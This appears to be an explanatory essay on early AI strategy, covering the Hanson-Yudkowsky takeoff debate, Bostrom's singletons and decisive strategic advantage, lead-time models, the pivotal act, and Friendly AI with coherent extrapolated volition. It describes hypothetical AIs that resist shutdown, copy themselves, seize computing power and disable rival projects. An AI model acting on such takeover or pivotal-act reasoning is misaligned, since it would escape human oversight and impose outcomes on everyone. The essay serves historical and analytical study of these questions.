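# From expected local AI takeoff to the pivotal act: how early AI strategy reasoned

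## The assumption and the reasoning built on it

Early AI strategy is a body of argument about what people should do if machines come to think better than humans. A small group of writers produced most of it between about 2000 and 2022, mainly at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford University. They started from the expectation that the first project to build such a machine would pull so far ahead of its rivals that it alone would decide what came next. By the early 2020s, some of them had concluded that the first project able to build such a machine safely would have to use it to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one.

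### Takeoff, local and fast

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. A superintelligence is far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Takeoff is the passage from AGI to superintelligence. LessWrong's *AI Takeoff*, a reference entry on a forum where much of this discussion took place, adds that the system ends up capable enough to control the fate of civilization. The argument has to establish that claim rather than assume it, so it is safer to use "takeoff" only for the rise in ability.

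Alignment means making an AI system reliably do what its makers intend, without catastrophic side effects. The *2015 MIRI Summer Fundraiser* (2015) gives the example of a very intelligent system that carries out whatever plans it predicts will soon lead to a cure for cancer. Such a system might work out that the surest plan involves kidnapping people for experiments, resisting shutdown and making backup copies of itself. It need not be malicious to do this, because it would be following its programmers' instructions exactly, and those instructions would not match what they meant.

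A takeoff is fast if it takes hours to months and slow if it takes years or decades. It is local if it happens inside one project while the rest of the world stays far behind, and global if many projects rise together. These are separate properties, and all four combinations are possible:

- Local and fast: a team of thirty people has an AI that redesigns itself over a weekend, then does so again, and by the end of the month no organization on Earth can match it.
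- Local and slow: one government buys most of the world's advanced chips, keeps its methods secret and pulls steadily away from everyone else over twenty years.
- Global and fast: dozens of firms run similar systems, copy each other's advances within days, and all go from human level to far beyond it in the same six months.
- Global and slow: AI improves and spreads roughly as electricity did, over decades, with many suppliers and nobody far in front.

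A fast takeoff does make a local one more plausible. Lead time is how long the second project takes to reach a level of capability after the first has reached it. A project with a lead of three months would finish a two-month takeoff before its nearest rival started, but in a twenty-year takeoff it would be only slightly ahead.

The economist Robin Hanson, who doubts the local and fast case, gives the clearest description of it in *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now* (2017). "Foom" is the nickname for a local, fast takeoff. In his scenario, a small team has an AI system, and both are tiny on a global scale. The team finds a big improvement in the system's architecture, then uses the improved system to quickly find several more, while other AI teams improve much less. The system becomes better than the whole rest of the world at some key task, perhaps stealing resources or innovating. It uses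 that advantage to gather resources until it is more powerful than everyone else put together. The whole process takes hours to months. Hanson notes that a person can expect machines much smarter than humans, expect them soon, and expect a world full of them to grow far faster than today's, and still think that no single small team will outrun the rest.

### Who expected it, and why

The expectation is mainly that of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins in July 2000, and the institute renamed itself MIRI in January 2013. MIRI (2024) says that the founders originally wanted to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky then decided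 that this assumption was completely wrong. Around 2003 the institute turned to the problem of Friendly AI, his term for a self-improving AI whose goals stay good for humanity.

MIRI's tax filings show how its view of its role changed. Until 2006, its stated purpose was to create "a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". From 2013, it was to ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact. Building such an intelligence was the last means listed, qualified by the words "as necessary". Since 2023, MIRI has put policy work and public communication ahead of research.

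Yudkowsky expected a local, fast takeoff because he expected the improvement to happen inside one system. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, takes the idea from I. J. Good, who proposed in 1965 that machines would one day be smart enough to make themselves smarter, would then find further improvements, and would quickly surpass human intelligence, a process he called an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky compared this loop to interest on a bond. If the owner puts the interest in a drawer, the money grows linearly, *y* = *mt*. If the owner buys more bonds with it, growth depends on how much is already there, d*y*/d*t* = *my*, and the money grows exponentially, as *e*^(*mt*). For a mind that improves its own ability to improve, he thought even exponential growth unlikely, because returns would have to diminish at just the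 right rate. He thought it more likely that improvements would either stop producing further improvements or run away. On this view, the system needs little outside help once it is running, so outsiders get little share in the gains.

Hanson, the main early critic, taught economics at George Mason University and was also a research associate at FHI, so the dispute was among a fairly small group of people. He and Yudkowsky argued in a long series of blog posts in late 2008, which MIRI later collected as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). The book begins with an imaginary company called UberTool, which owns a set of tools that are good for improving one another. UberTool sells almost nothing, keeps the improved tools for its own toolmakers, and plans to emerge only when its costs are low enough to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what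 it would take to convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

Hanson then offered a real case, that of Douglas Engelbart, who understood in 1962 that computers could be tools for making better tools. Engelbart led a skilled team on that plan, and in 1968 he showed an audience of a thousand professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. By the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding and the team had dispersed. Hanson argued that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users, and that no small group can supply them alone. Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's self-improvement loop was too weak. He said theważne factor is how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further improvement, and he thought this explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart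 did not. The Engelbart case is decent evidence about teams of people with better software, but the dispute is about how far it applies to a system that rewrites its own design, and one historical example can't settle that.

*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* credits Paul Christiano with reviving and extending Hanson's case for a gradual takeoff in 2018, though Christiano still put the chance of a fast one at about a third.

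How to keep AI safe depends partly on who is right. Hanson points out that most firms, cities and nations are already much more powerful than most individuals, and in his view smarter too. Law, competition, social norms and politics mostly keep them in check. If AI systems develop together, he sees no obvious reason for those controls to stop working, and a project that loses control of its system mainly creates a problem for itself. If one small system can outgrow everyone else, the controls may fail all at once, and safety then depends much more on that system's initial design.

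### Singletons and decisive advantage

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who founded FHI, supplied the concepts used to define winning. FHI called its work on humanity's long-run prospects "macrostrategy", which included AI strategy. For instance, FHI (2017) reported that Bostrom had begun a project on the options open to people working on AI safety if AGI came soon.

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxes and territory. A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, and a friendly superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart would all be singletons. Bostrom also counts a world in which all advanced cultures have come to share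 the same basic values. A singleton may contain any number of people pursuing their own ends, as a liberal state does. A world government on Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach.

All singletons can solve coordination problems that a group of independent powers may be unable to solve, such as an arms race in new weapons. But Bostrom acknowledged that if a singleton goes bad, no one is left to overtake it, invade it, take in its refugees or show its people a better way to live, as other states can when one state goes bad. He thought it more likely than not that life from Earth would eventually form a singleton, though he called the question open.

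In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let its holder achieve complete world domination. His 2005 paper already contains the idea. It describes an agency that gains "a decisive lead" through a breakthrough in AI or molecular nanotechnology (building things atom by atom) and uses it to keep others from catching up. A decisive strategic advantage does not always lead to a singleton, because the project that holds it may decline to use it. A singleton could also come about by treaty, with no project ever far ahead.

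### The six steps

With these terms the reasoning can go into six steps.

1. The first system past a certain threshold of capability gets far ahead before its rivals catch up.
2. Whoever holds that system can settle the outcome. If its makers have failed to align it, the system itself will do the settling.
3. Other projects keep arriving, and any of them may be unaligned, so the danger lasts until someone ends it.
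4. The first aligned project must therefore end it.
5. A limited system is enough for this, and safer than a sovereign, which is an AI that acts on its own in the world in pursuit of broad, long-range goals.
6. Careful people should therefore try to be first, or help a careful project to be first.

The claim that the danger persists is probably the least familiar of these. LessWrong's entry on the "pivotal act" (an action that makes a good long-run outcome far more likely) explains it with a deck of cards. The aces are superintelligences, red for good and black for catastrophic, and most of the other cards are lesser AI systems. Dealing continues until an ace turns up or a special card stops it. A chess program or a stock-trading system leaves the rest of the deck unchanged, so a long run of harmless cards is no reason to feel safe.

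The list is a reconstruction. The closest list in the original texts, which MIRI (2017) published in a fundraising appeal, works backwards. MIRI started from a good long-run future and asked how it would most likely come about, then asked the same about that answer, and so on back to the present. MIRI reasoned that a good future needs a stable period in which people can think without hurry. That requires ending the "acute risk period", the time during which some project may build an AGI that causes an existential catastrophe. Ending it needs a powerful technology, which a limited and aligned AGI could help to develop. Such an AGI needs a careful project with enough of a lead to spend time on safety. MIRI added that it knew of no project that met its conditions.

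This kind of reasoning describes what success would probably look like, but it does not show that success is likely or that MIRI meant to be the project in question. At least two readers took the list for MIRI's own plan. *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"* corrected them, explaining that MIRI was not trying to develop AGI and hoped to help those who were trying to develop it choose designs that people can align.

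Few authors held all six steps at once. Hanson rejected the first. Bostrom in 2005 thought a singleton likely in the end, but his paper doesn't commit him to the view that a lone AI project should create one. The steps also mix forecasts with advice, and someone can accept the forecasts but reject the advice. In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, Wei Dai (2025) revisits his old case against the institute's plan to build a Friendly AI itself. One of his objections is that nobody should trust a small team to check its own work when it is aiming for speed and secrecy. This objection holds even if the team is right about the race.

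The steps also did not appear together or in order. Yudkowsky was writing about a first mover in superintelligence by about 2001. The preference for a limited system came about fifteen years later, and MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) still listed "task-directed AGI" among the subjects the institute had yet to write up properly. It is unclear exactly when Yudkowsky came to prefer a limited system, and a researcher who debated the matter with Wei Dai in 2025 did not know.

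The difference between a sovereign AI and a limited one seems to have affected the rest of the reasoning. As long as the plan was to build a sovereign AI, the later projects needed little separate thought, because a benevolent superintelligence in charge of the future would deal with them. A limited AI does only the job its operators set and then stops, so somebody has to decide what that job is.

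## How long a lead the first project was expected to have

The first of the six steps needs one system to get far ahead before its rivals catch up. Whether that happens depends partly on how long the project's lead is compared with takeoff, and partly on whether its gains stay inside the project. If a leader's discoveries reach everyone else within days, its head start gives it very little advantage.

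### Yudkowsky's case for a small lead

In his 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky defined a fast takeoff as one lasting weeks or hours, after which the system could quickly produce technology that would take humans decades. He thought this would probably include molecular nanotechnology, which the system might reach by ordering custom proteins over the internet from a supplier that delivers within seventy-two hours. If takeoff is that quick, the first project only needs to start a few weeks before the next one, and doesn't have to be unusually rich or good.

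Yudkowsky explained the suddenness by comparing it to a nuclear chain reaction. The reaction dies away if each neutron leads to the release of 0.9994 more, and grows if each leads to 1.0006 more. Adding uranium to a pile can raise that number above one, even though the neutrons behave as before. He thought extra computing power could have a similar effect on an AI's self-improvement. He imagined an AI running on a thousand processors and improving itself so slowly that the changes it has already planned will take another fifty years. It then takes over poorly defended computers across the internet, or finds a legal way to rent a great many. Even if ten thousand times the computing power made it only ten times faster, those changes would take five years. Each later improvement would also run on the larger machine, so the remaining time would shrink further.

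Processor speeds gave Yudkowsky another reason to expect a takeoff to last weeks instead of decades. A chip running at two billion cycles a second can perform about 10^15 sequential operations in a week and about 10^19 in a century. A week and a century are very different to a human, but he saw no reason for the number of operations a takeoff needs to fall in the narrow range between those two figures. He expected a system either to improve so slowly that it seemed stuck or to improve too fast for anyone to respond.

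Hanson compared this to a business plan for a million-dollar venture. The planner studies many models of demand, finds that nearly all of them end in either failure or billions in profit, and argues that even a 0.1% chance of the billions justifies the investment. Hanson objected that very few million-dollar investments ever return billions, no matter how many models produce that result. Clock speed also isn't the only limit on research. An AI that thinks a million times faster than a person may still have to wait for an experiment to finish or a factory to deliver chips.

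Yudkowsky said his argument would still hold if takeoff lasted two years rather than a week. Hanson replied that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a secret for two years may be difficult but is hardly unheard of. The two-year version is weaker than the original, because few projects could count on a two-year head start. The gains would also have to stay inside the project during takeoff.

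Yudkowsky also argued that AIs would find it hard to share what they had learned. If two AIs see an apple for the first time, and each forms its own concept of it and builds further ideas on that concept, their thoughts are in effect written in different languages, even if both run the same source code. If their designs differ as well, passing knowledge between them takes an immense amount of work. Yudkowsky pointed out that AI researchers in 2008 could sometimes obtain standard data, such as a collection of chess games, but could not buy ready-made knowledge and plug it into a new program. It was easier to let the program learn everything again. He expected improvements to an AI's code to be hard to share too, because a system can modify its own code much more easily than it can adapt the change for a system with a different design.

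He acknowledged that sufficiently sophisticated AIs might overcome this barrier. But he argued that an AI that can understand another system's improvement and rebuild it for its own design can already do AI theory, so its own takeoff should have begun by then. On this view, trade between AIs becomes possible too late to hold the leader back.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) tried to make the dispute easier to test by proposing that each side write down its curves for the return on investment in intelligence and state which versions it thought history had ruled out. He also returned to locality. Knowledge helps to produce more knowledge, but the country with the most doesn't pull steadily away from the rest, because knowledge crosses borders. Early humans did pull away from chimpanzees, which had no way to acquire human genes. An outline of the paper, *New report*,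 also lists the minimal conditions for starting a takeoff as a "great open uncertainty". This is a large concession, because a project's lead when takeoff starts depends on what is needed to start it.

### Hanson's case that gains spread

Hanson's main objection to Yudkowsky's scenario in the 2008 debate was that it was too local, while most other critics thought it was too fast. He asked readers to imagine several firms competing to make the next lawnmower or mobile phone, and to consider how much better the best product would be than the next best. The gap grows if firms have very unequal resources, if winning once makes it easier to win again, or if quality depends on a few crucial design choices. It shrinks if firms buy parts from one another, follow common standards, or can learn what their rivals are doing. With more competitors, the best one is further above the average but closer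 to its nearest rival.

Yudkowsky accepted all these factors and added some of his own, including resources that only one party can use. Many projects can use the same good design, but if an AI has seized computing power and can defend it, nobody else can use it.

Hanson then applied the factors to history. The form of life that exists today seems to have eliminated every other form that may have started on Earth. Farming and industry spread much more widely, which Hanson attributed mainly to information leaking more easily. He expected the next great jump in growth to be worldwide too, unless AI brought new barriers to sharing, more like the one between humans and chimpanzees than those between farming peoples or industrial nations. He and Yudkowsky therefore agreed fairly closely on which factors mattered but disagreed about which historical case AI would resemble.

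Hanson thought Yudkowsky had taken his evidence about incompatible designs from the wrong people. Academic visionaries, unlike commercial developers, have little reason to make their systems compatible. Most new technologies begin in many forms, such as steam-powered cars and mail by pneumatic tube. Then builders find out what works, customers settle on a few approaches, and competitors make small variations on a common design. Hanson expected people who started from scratch to lose to groups that shared enough standards to build on one another's work.

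This reflected a disagreement about what makes a mind capable. Hanson distinguished a system's architecture, its most important and least modular features, from its content, the many small parts that developers can add or exchange. If AI improves mainly by accumulating content, he argued, the whole industry may grow very quickly, but it is hard to see how one project could get far ahead. He thought the leader would need a long series of powerful architectural insights that nobody else had. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would multiply it by about a million. Hanson said this was nowhere near enough, because a system that takes over must outdo roughly all of the world's ten billion or so people, which would take about thirty-three doublings from one human's ability. Yudkowsky thought much less would be enough. He guessed that an AI past the critical point would need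 to improve between a hundredfold and a millionfold to reach nanotechnology, which would supply the rest of the capability it needed.

In a later post, Hanson compared minds to cities. The land around New York is worth trillions of dollars because of how the city is organized, yet nobody deeply understands why it works so well. Someone who discovered a complete theory of cities could in principle design a far better one, attract everybody to it and become immensely rich. Few people worry about this, because they expect a good city to come from getting thousands of details right, and Hanson expected the same of minds.

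Events since 2008 have supported both Hanson and Yudkowsky on some points. The leading developers now build broadly similar language models, based on a neural-network design called the transformer, and techniques spread quickly between them. That looks much more like the common standards Hanson expected than the incompatible systems Yudkowsky expected. Hanson was also right that an AI would need to inherit large amounts of human knowledge. But he called it "pure fantasy" to think that feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture could produce human-level intelligence, and a fairly simple architecture trained on huge amounts of text has gone much further than he expected. None of this settles what would happen once AI systems do most of the work of improving AI, which is the period Yudkowsky's claim concerns.

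### Bostrom's comparison with past races

In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compared the length of takeoff with the gaps in earlier technology races. His table lists the years in which various countries acquired important military and space technologies. These are the dates for the United States and the Soviet Union, which came first or second in every case, with the difference in calendar years added.

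| Technology | United States | Soviet Union | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fission bomb | 1945 | 1949 | 4 |
| Fusion bomb | 1952 | 1953 | 1 |
| Satellite launch | 1958 | 1957 | 1 |
| Human spaceflight | 1961 | 1961 | 0 |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile | 1959 | 1960 | 1 |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | 1970 | 1975 | 5 |

The average difference is two years and the median is one. Six races between the same two superpowers are a small sample, and the figures depend on what counts as reaching the same level, as would any measure of a lead in AI. Yuri Gagarin and Alan Shepard flew in space less than a month apart, but only Gagarin orbited the Earth. An American first reached orbit ten months after he did. The Soviet bomb of 1953 used a more limited design than the American one of 1952, and the Soviet Union did not test a comparable two-stage weapon until 1955.

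The fission bomb also complicates Hanson's argument from leaks. Soviet spies obtained the American plutonium design in 1945, and the first Soviet bomb was largely a copy of it, but the Soviet Union still needed four years to produce the plutonium and build the bomb. A leak closes a gap quickly only if knowledge is all the follower lacks, and a project short of chips or electricity might stay behind even with the leader's code.

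Bostrom thought globalization and better surveillance might shorten the typical gap between projects, but he doubted it would disappear unless projects deliberately coordinated. Some teams have better staff or happen to find better ideas. A rival that has chosen a worse approach may need many months to switch, even if it can see exactly what the leader is doing.

Bostrom divided takeoffs into fast ones, lasting minutes to days; moderate ones, lasting months or years; and slow ones, lasting decades or centuries. In a fast takeoff, he thought it very unlikely that two projects would be close enough to go through it at the same time, so the leader would almost certainly finish before anyone else began. In a moderate takeoff, he thought one project might go through it alone or several might go through it at once. In a slow takeoff, he expected several projects to go through it together, with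 none ever far enough ahead to overwhelm the others. The chapter's support for the claim that the first project decides the outcome therefore depends on takeoff being quick, and most of the support for that condition comes from his argument in the previous chapter that it probably will be.

Katja Grace (2014), who led an online reading group on this chapter, discussed the period before "crossover" in *Superintelligence 7*. Crossover is Bostrom's term for the point after which a system's improvement comes mainly from its own work. Before then, most of the improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast. A leader that improves quickly because AI research in general is going well is therefore not necessarily increasing its lead. On this reasoning, a project's lead at crossover is probably an ordinary one, of the size that separates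 competing research teams.

The group also discussed how much growth a small project would need after that. One estimate was that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about ten thousand times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. One participant replied that a project need not outproduce everyone, because it might aim only at the world's armed forces or steal resources faster than others could create them. Paul Christiano, the AI researcher who later revived the case for a gradual takeoff, was doubtful. He noted that even a ten-thousandfold increase would leave such a team with a modest share of world output. He also thought AI looked better suited to production than to war, so a firm that grew very rich was more likely to have its assets confiscated than to get away with taking everyone else's.

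Christiano found it more plausible that the value of resources would change abruptly. A company with 0.01% of the world's resources might suddenly hold 90% of them because something it already owned, such as capacity for AI research, had become the most important thing in the economy. He thought this unlikely, especially if people saw it coming. Unless change was very rapid, he saw little reason to treat AI differently from other technologies.

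Members of the reading group disagreed about whether even the four-year American lead in nuclear weapons had been decisive. One argued that the United States could have attacked Soviet cities in the first year and then dominated the world. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and that a few bombs would not have crippled it. Grace added that the United States was already a large part of the world, and that a small group would have found domination much harder. Whether a lead is decisive therefore depends on what its holder can do with it and what the holder had at the start, as well as on its length.

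### Putting numbers on the gap

A simple model shows how the first project's chance of finishing takeoff before a second project starts depends on the length of takeoff. Suppose the gap between their starts is uncertain but averages six months, and follows an exponential distribution, in which short gaps are common and long ones increasingly rare. If *m* is the average gap and *T* is the length of takeoff, that chance is *e*^(−*T*/*m*).

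The chance is about 96% for a one-week takeoff, 37% for a six-month takeoff, and 0.005% for a five-year takeoff. The table also gives results for an average gap of two years, which is the average of the six races in Bostrom's table.

| Length of takeoff | Average gap of six months | Average gap of two years |
|---|---:|---:|
| One week | 96% | 99% |
| Six months | 37% | 78% |
| Two years | 2% | 37% |
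| Five years | 0.005% | 8% |

The leader's chance of finishing alone depends almost entirely on the length of takeoff relative to the average gap. Someone who expects a one-week takeoff can be quite wrong about the gap and still conclude that the leader will finish alone, because quadrupling the average gap raises that chance only from 96% to 99%. Someone who expects a six-month takeoff needs to know much more about the gap, since the same change raises the chance from 37% to 78%. The dispute between Yudkowsky and his critics therefore kept returning to speed, even though Hanson would have preferred to argue about sharing.

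The 0.005% figure for five years is less reliable than the others because it depends heavily on the shape of the distribution. Suppose the gap averaged five years in one-twentieth of races, perhaps because the leader in those races had found something nobody else could copy. The overall chance of a gap longer than five years would then be nearly 2%, about four hundred times higher than 0.005%.

With an average gap of six months, the model has the first project finishing a two-year takeoff before the second project starts only about 2% of the time. So the head start alone can't support Yudkowsky's claim that his argument would still hold if takeoff took two years. The claim also needs the leader's gains to stay inside the project, or the leader to hold its rivals back once it is ahead. The model includes neither effect. It treats the two takeoffs as independent, so it also leaves out the leaks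 that Hanson expected, which would let the second project start sooner.

Requiring the first project to finish its takeoff before any other starts is also a demanding test, because a project that is only halfway through may already be far too strong for a new rival to catch. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, later argued that even a slow takeoff could give someone a decisive advantage.

### Gaps between developers since 2024

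Nobody could measure these gaps for general AI systems in 2008 or 2014. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, now measures related gaps with a capability index that combines results from many tests. In 2025 it estimated that open models, which anyone can download and run, trailed closed ones by about three months. In January 2026 it estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months.

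These figures fit Hanson's expectations better than the view that the leading project would be years ahead, and they are fairly close to the six months in the example. If the gap averaged three months, the first project would finish a one-week takeoff alone about 93% of the time and a six-month takeoff alone about 14% of the time.

If a new model took first place on the index about every seven weeks, it would be a mistake to use seven weeks in the formula, because time at the top measures how long a model stays first, while lead time measures how long a rival takes to match it. Suppose a developer releases the best model in January and replaces it with a better one of its own in March, while its nearest rival doesn't match the January model until October. The January model was first for two months, but the developer's lead was nine months. Time at the top can also overstate the lead. If a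 model stays first for a year with a rival just below it the whole time, the practical lead is close to zero. Treating seven weeks as the average gap would cut the chance for a six-month takeoff from 37% to about 2%.

The figures for open and Chinese models come closer to measuring lead times, but they compare groups of developers rather than individual projects. The project in second place is often another closed American one, so the gap between first and second may be shorter than either figure.

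All these measurements use models that outsiders can test, and a developer may have better ones that it has not released. Suppose one company finishes a model in January, uses it privately for research and releases it in June, while a competitor finishes an equally good model in May and also releases it in June. The two would look tied in public rankings, although the first company had a four-month lead. Hanson's imaginary company UberTool planned to use its own tools privately on a much larger scale, and a company in the middle of a local takeoff would have strong reasons to do the same. Public rankings are therefore an unreliable way to detect a local takeoff, though they are reasonable evidence about the pace of ordinary competition.

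Even an accurate figure for the private gap would not refute Yudkowsky. He claimed that the gap would open up during takeoff, when a system's own work had become the main source of its improvement, and he could accept that rivals would be close together beforehand. Suppose the leader is eight weeks ahead and capability, on some suitable scale, doubles once a year. The leader is then about 11% more capable than its rival. If capability starts doubling every two weeks for both projects and the lead stays at eight weeks, that lead amounts to four doublings, which makes the leader sixteen times more capable.

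The measured gaps limit what someone who expects a local takeoff can assume. If the leader enters takeoff only a few months ahead, it must either complete most of the takeoff in that time or stop its rivals from learning what it has learned. At present, rivals can use the leader's products, read much of its research and hire its staff. The leader could restrict some of this access, but it would have to give up revenue or slow its own recruitment, and its competitors would probably notice.

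## The first answer: a sovereign Friendly AI

Yudkowsky expected the first superintelligence to settle the outcome, so the outcome would depend on its goals. If it were hostile or indifferent, a safer system built a year later would come too late, but a benevolent one could protect people from whatever anyone built afterwards. From about 2000 to 2013, the Singularity Institute therefore worked towards a sovereign Friendly AI, which had to exist before anyone finished another kind of superintelligence.

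### Getting it right once

Yudkowsky (2006) made the fullest strategic case for this in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter drafted for a book published in 2008. He sorted ways of reducing a risk by how many people have to cooperate. A unanimous strategy fails if even one small group defects. A majoritarian strategy needs most members of a large existing group, such as a legislature or the member states of the United Nations. A local strategy needs only enough talent, money and determination in one place to complete a particular task.

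He thought unanimous strategies were unworkable. Majoritarian ones sometimes succeed, but their supporters have to build a movement over decades, and he warned that history books mostly leave out the movements that failed. Raising a hundred million dollars is hard, but he considered it much easier than changing global politics. So he preferred a local strategy wherever one could work.

Whether such an approach can work for AI depends on what AI systems can do to people and to each other. Yudkowsky regarded this as a fact about the technology that no one could change by vote or agreement. He described four possibilities.

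| What an unfriendly AI can do | What Friendly AIs can do | Strategy required |
|---|---|---|
| The first AI cannot cause a global catastrophe alone | A majority of Friendly AIs can protect people from a few unfriendly ones | Majoritarian |
| The first AI cannot cause a global catastrophe alone | One Friendly AI, working with human institutions, can hold off any number of unfriendly ones | Local, and fairly easy |
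| The first AI past a key threshold can wipe out humanity | The first AI past that threshold can stop hostile ones from arising or doing harm | Local, and extremely difficult |
| A single AI can destroy humanity even if Friendly AIs try to prevent it | No AI can stop researchers from building one system after another | Unanimous, so in practice hopeless |

He called the third case a "first-mover effect" and thought it the most likely. In the simplest version, an AI takes off over weeks with no rival close behind. Two AIs might also be almost level, but one could work out how proteins fold three days before the other and reach nanotechnology six hours before it. Six hours would be enough if the leader could then disable its rival's research. An AI might also seize the internet's computing power and use it to slow down every other project.

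The six-hour case answers part of the objection from short leads. If a leader can act against its rivals as soon as it is ahead, it doesn't need to finish its takeoff before they start theirs. But the case assumes that a very small research advantage gives the leader physical control almost immediately. If building the first working nanotechnology took another month of trial and error, the leader would lose most of the benefit of those six hours.

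Yudkowsky concluded from the first-mover effect that people only had to get Friendly AI right once, in one place, which a small project could in principle do. But he also thought they had to get it right on the first attempt, and before anyone else built an AI to a lower standard.

He did not claim to be certain that intelligence would jump sharply, but he argued that it was safer to plan as if it would, since a design that stays Friendly through a very fast takeoff should also stay Friendly through a slow one. If no jump came, supporters could switch to a majoritarian strategy of making most AIs Friendly. This seems right about the engineering, but less so about the politics. By his own account a majoritarian strategy takes decades, so people who learned that takeoff was slow only after it began might have too little time to build the movement they needed. The fallback works best if takeoff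 is very slow, and works badly if it lasts, say, five years.

### What the AI would aim at

A sovereign AI needs a goal that its makers would be content to see it pursue when nobody could stop it. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed such a goal, usually called CEV. CEV is what humanity would want if it knew more and thought better, where those wishes agree. He presented this as his view as of May 2004 and expected to revise the details.

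He considered choosing the goal harder than keeping a goal stable while an AI rewrites itself, which he thought was relatively straightforward in theory, but easier than specifying any goal that would not automatically wipe out humanity. As an example of the last problem, he imagined researchers training an AI to make humans smile, and said the AI might end up filling the solar system with tiny smiling faces. He compared arguing over the ideal goal to planning the victory party before the revolution, since what the designers wanted would make no difference to the result until someone solved that problem.

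CEV starts from the difference between what people ask for and what they want. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he believes the diamond is inside, but it is in box B. Giving him box A would do what he asked without helping him. Yudkowsky called box A Fred's decision and box B his "volition", because Fred would choose box B if he knew where the diamond was.

The AI would build a model of each person and work out how that person's wishes would change under four conditions:

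- They know more, as when Fred learns which box holds the diamond.
- They think faster or better. Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might see, after another week's thought, a much simpler way to get it.
- They are more like the people they wish they were. Fred has decided to kill Steve and says that Steve is a danger to others. In fact he hates Steve, believes that hatred is never a reason to kill, and would be horrified by his decision if the hatred faded. His volition does not include the murder.
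- They have "grown up farther together", which means that the model includes how people would influence each other, instead of having each of them think alone.

The AI would then look for coherence among these extrapolated wishes. Yudkowsky defined coherence as strong agreement between many people, without strong disagreement from others. A person's wish counts for less if it is "muddled" (it contradicts itself) or has a wide "spread" (the AI can't predict what the person would end up wanting). A firm wish counts for more than a casual one, so CEV is not a majority vote. In his example, a weak and muddled preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong and clear preference against it held by 10%. He gave no formula for weighing the strength of a preference against the number of people who hold it.

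When people's wishes conflict, the AI mostly refrains from acting. Yudkowsky wanted it to be easier to block an action than to authorize one, and wanted the AI to need much less agreement to prevent a narrow range of futures than to steer humanity into one. Suppose our descendants in the very distant future would probably come to value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive can follow. He thought this a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. The AI waits and leaves the options open when the future depends on choices humanity hasn't yet made.

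These rules help explain why the plan had no separate step for dealing with rivals. Very few people would want a badly designed AI to kill everyone, however their wishes were extrapolated. Preventing that also means ruling something out, which requires the least agreement under CEV. So an AI following CEV would probably guard against dangerous AI projects even if humanity agreed on little else.

If people's wishes turn out to be too chaotic to extrapolate, a young Friendly AI is supposed to stop guessing and call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down. Yudkowsky wanted any such failure to be visible and safe. This particular AI would do no harm, but the world would be as exposed to the next project as before, and the programmers would have to fix the problem while their rivals caught up.

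CEV was also far from programmable. Yudkowsky described the central step, from a model of Fred's brain to a statement of Fred's volition, as the AI doing "something complicated". He called his measures of muddle and spread ad hoc and expected to replace them. Whether human wishes would converge at all under these conditions was and remains an open question. CEV did offer the builders a reason not to write their own moral opinions into the system, and it described the kind of answer they should look for instead.

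### Who would build it

The Singularity Institute expected to build the AI itself, as its original purpose implied. In 2001, Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* described the design features and cognitive architecture that he thought would make an AI benevolent.

Yudkowsky later became much more pessimistic about his early ideas. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he recalled realizing in late 2002 what the AI designs he had proposed in 1997 would have done. This seems to have convinced him that building a Friendly AI required more care, but not to have changed his belief that someone had to build one.

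Yudkowsky was still explicit about the institute's role in a video that first appeared online in 2011. According to a partial transcript by a participant in the discussion of *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, he said that his job as a research fellow was to work out how to build a Friendly AI and then build it. The institute had other concerns, such as drawing attention to the problem and encouraging others to work on it, but he summarized its core reasoning as "Someone has to do it. 'Someone' is us." It is unclear when he recorded the video, so it is better evidence for the decade before 2011 than for 2011 itself.

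The institute sometimes described its aim more broadly. Yudkowsky and colleagues described it as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion, which the institute could do without building anything. The aims stated in its tax filings also changed in stages, and by 2010 they included developing the theory of safe self-improving AI and improving humanity's chances of surviving future technology.

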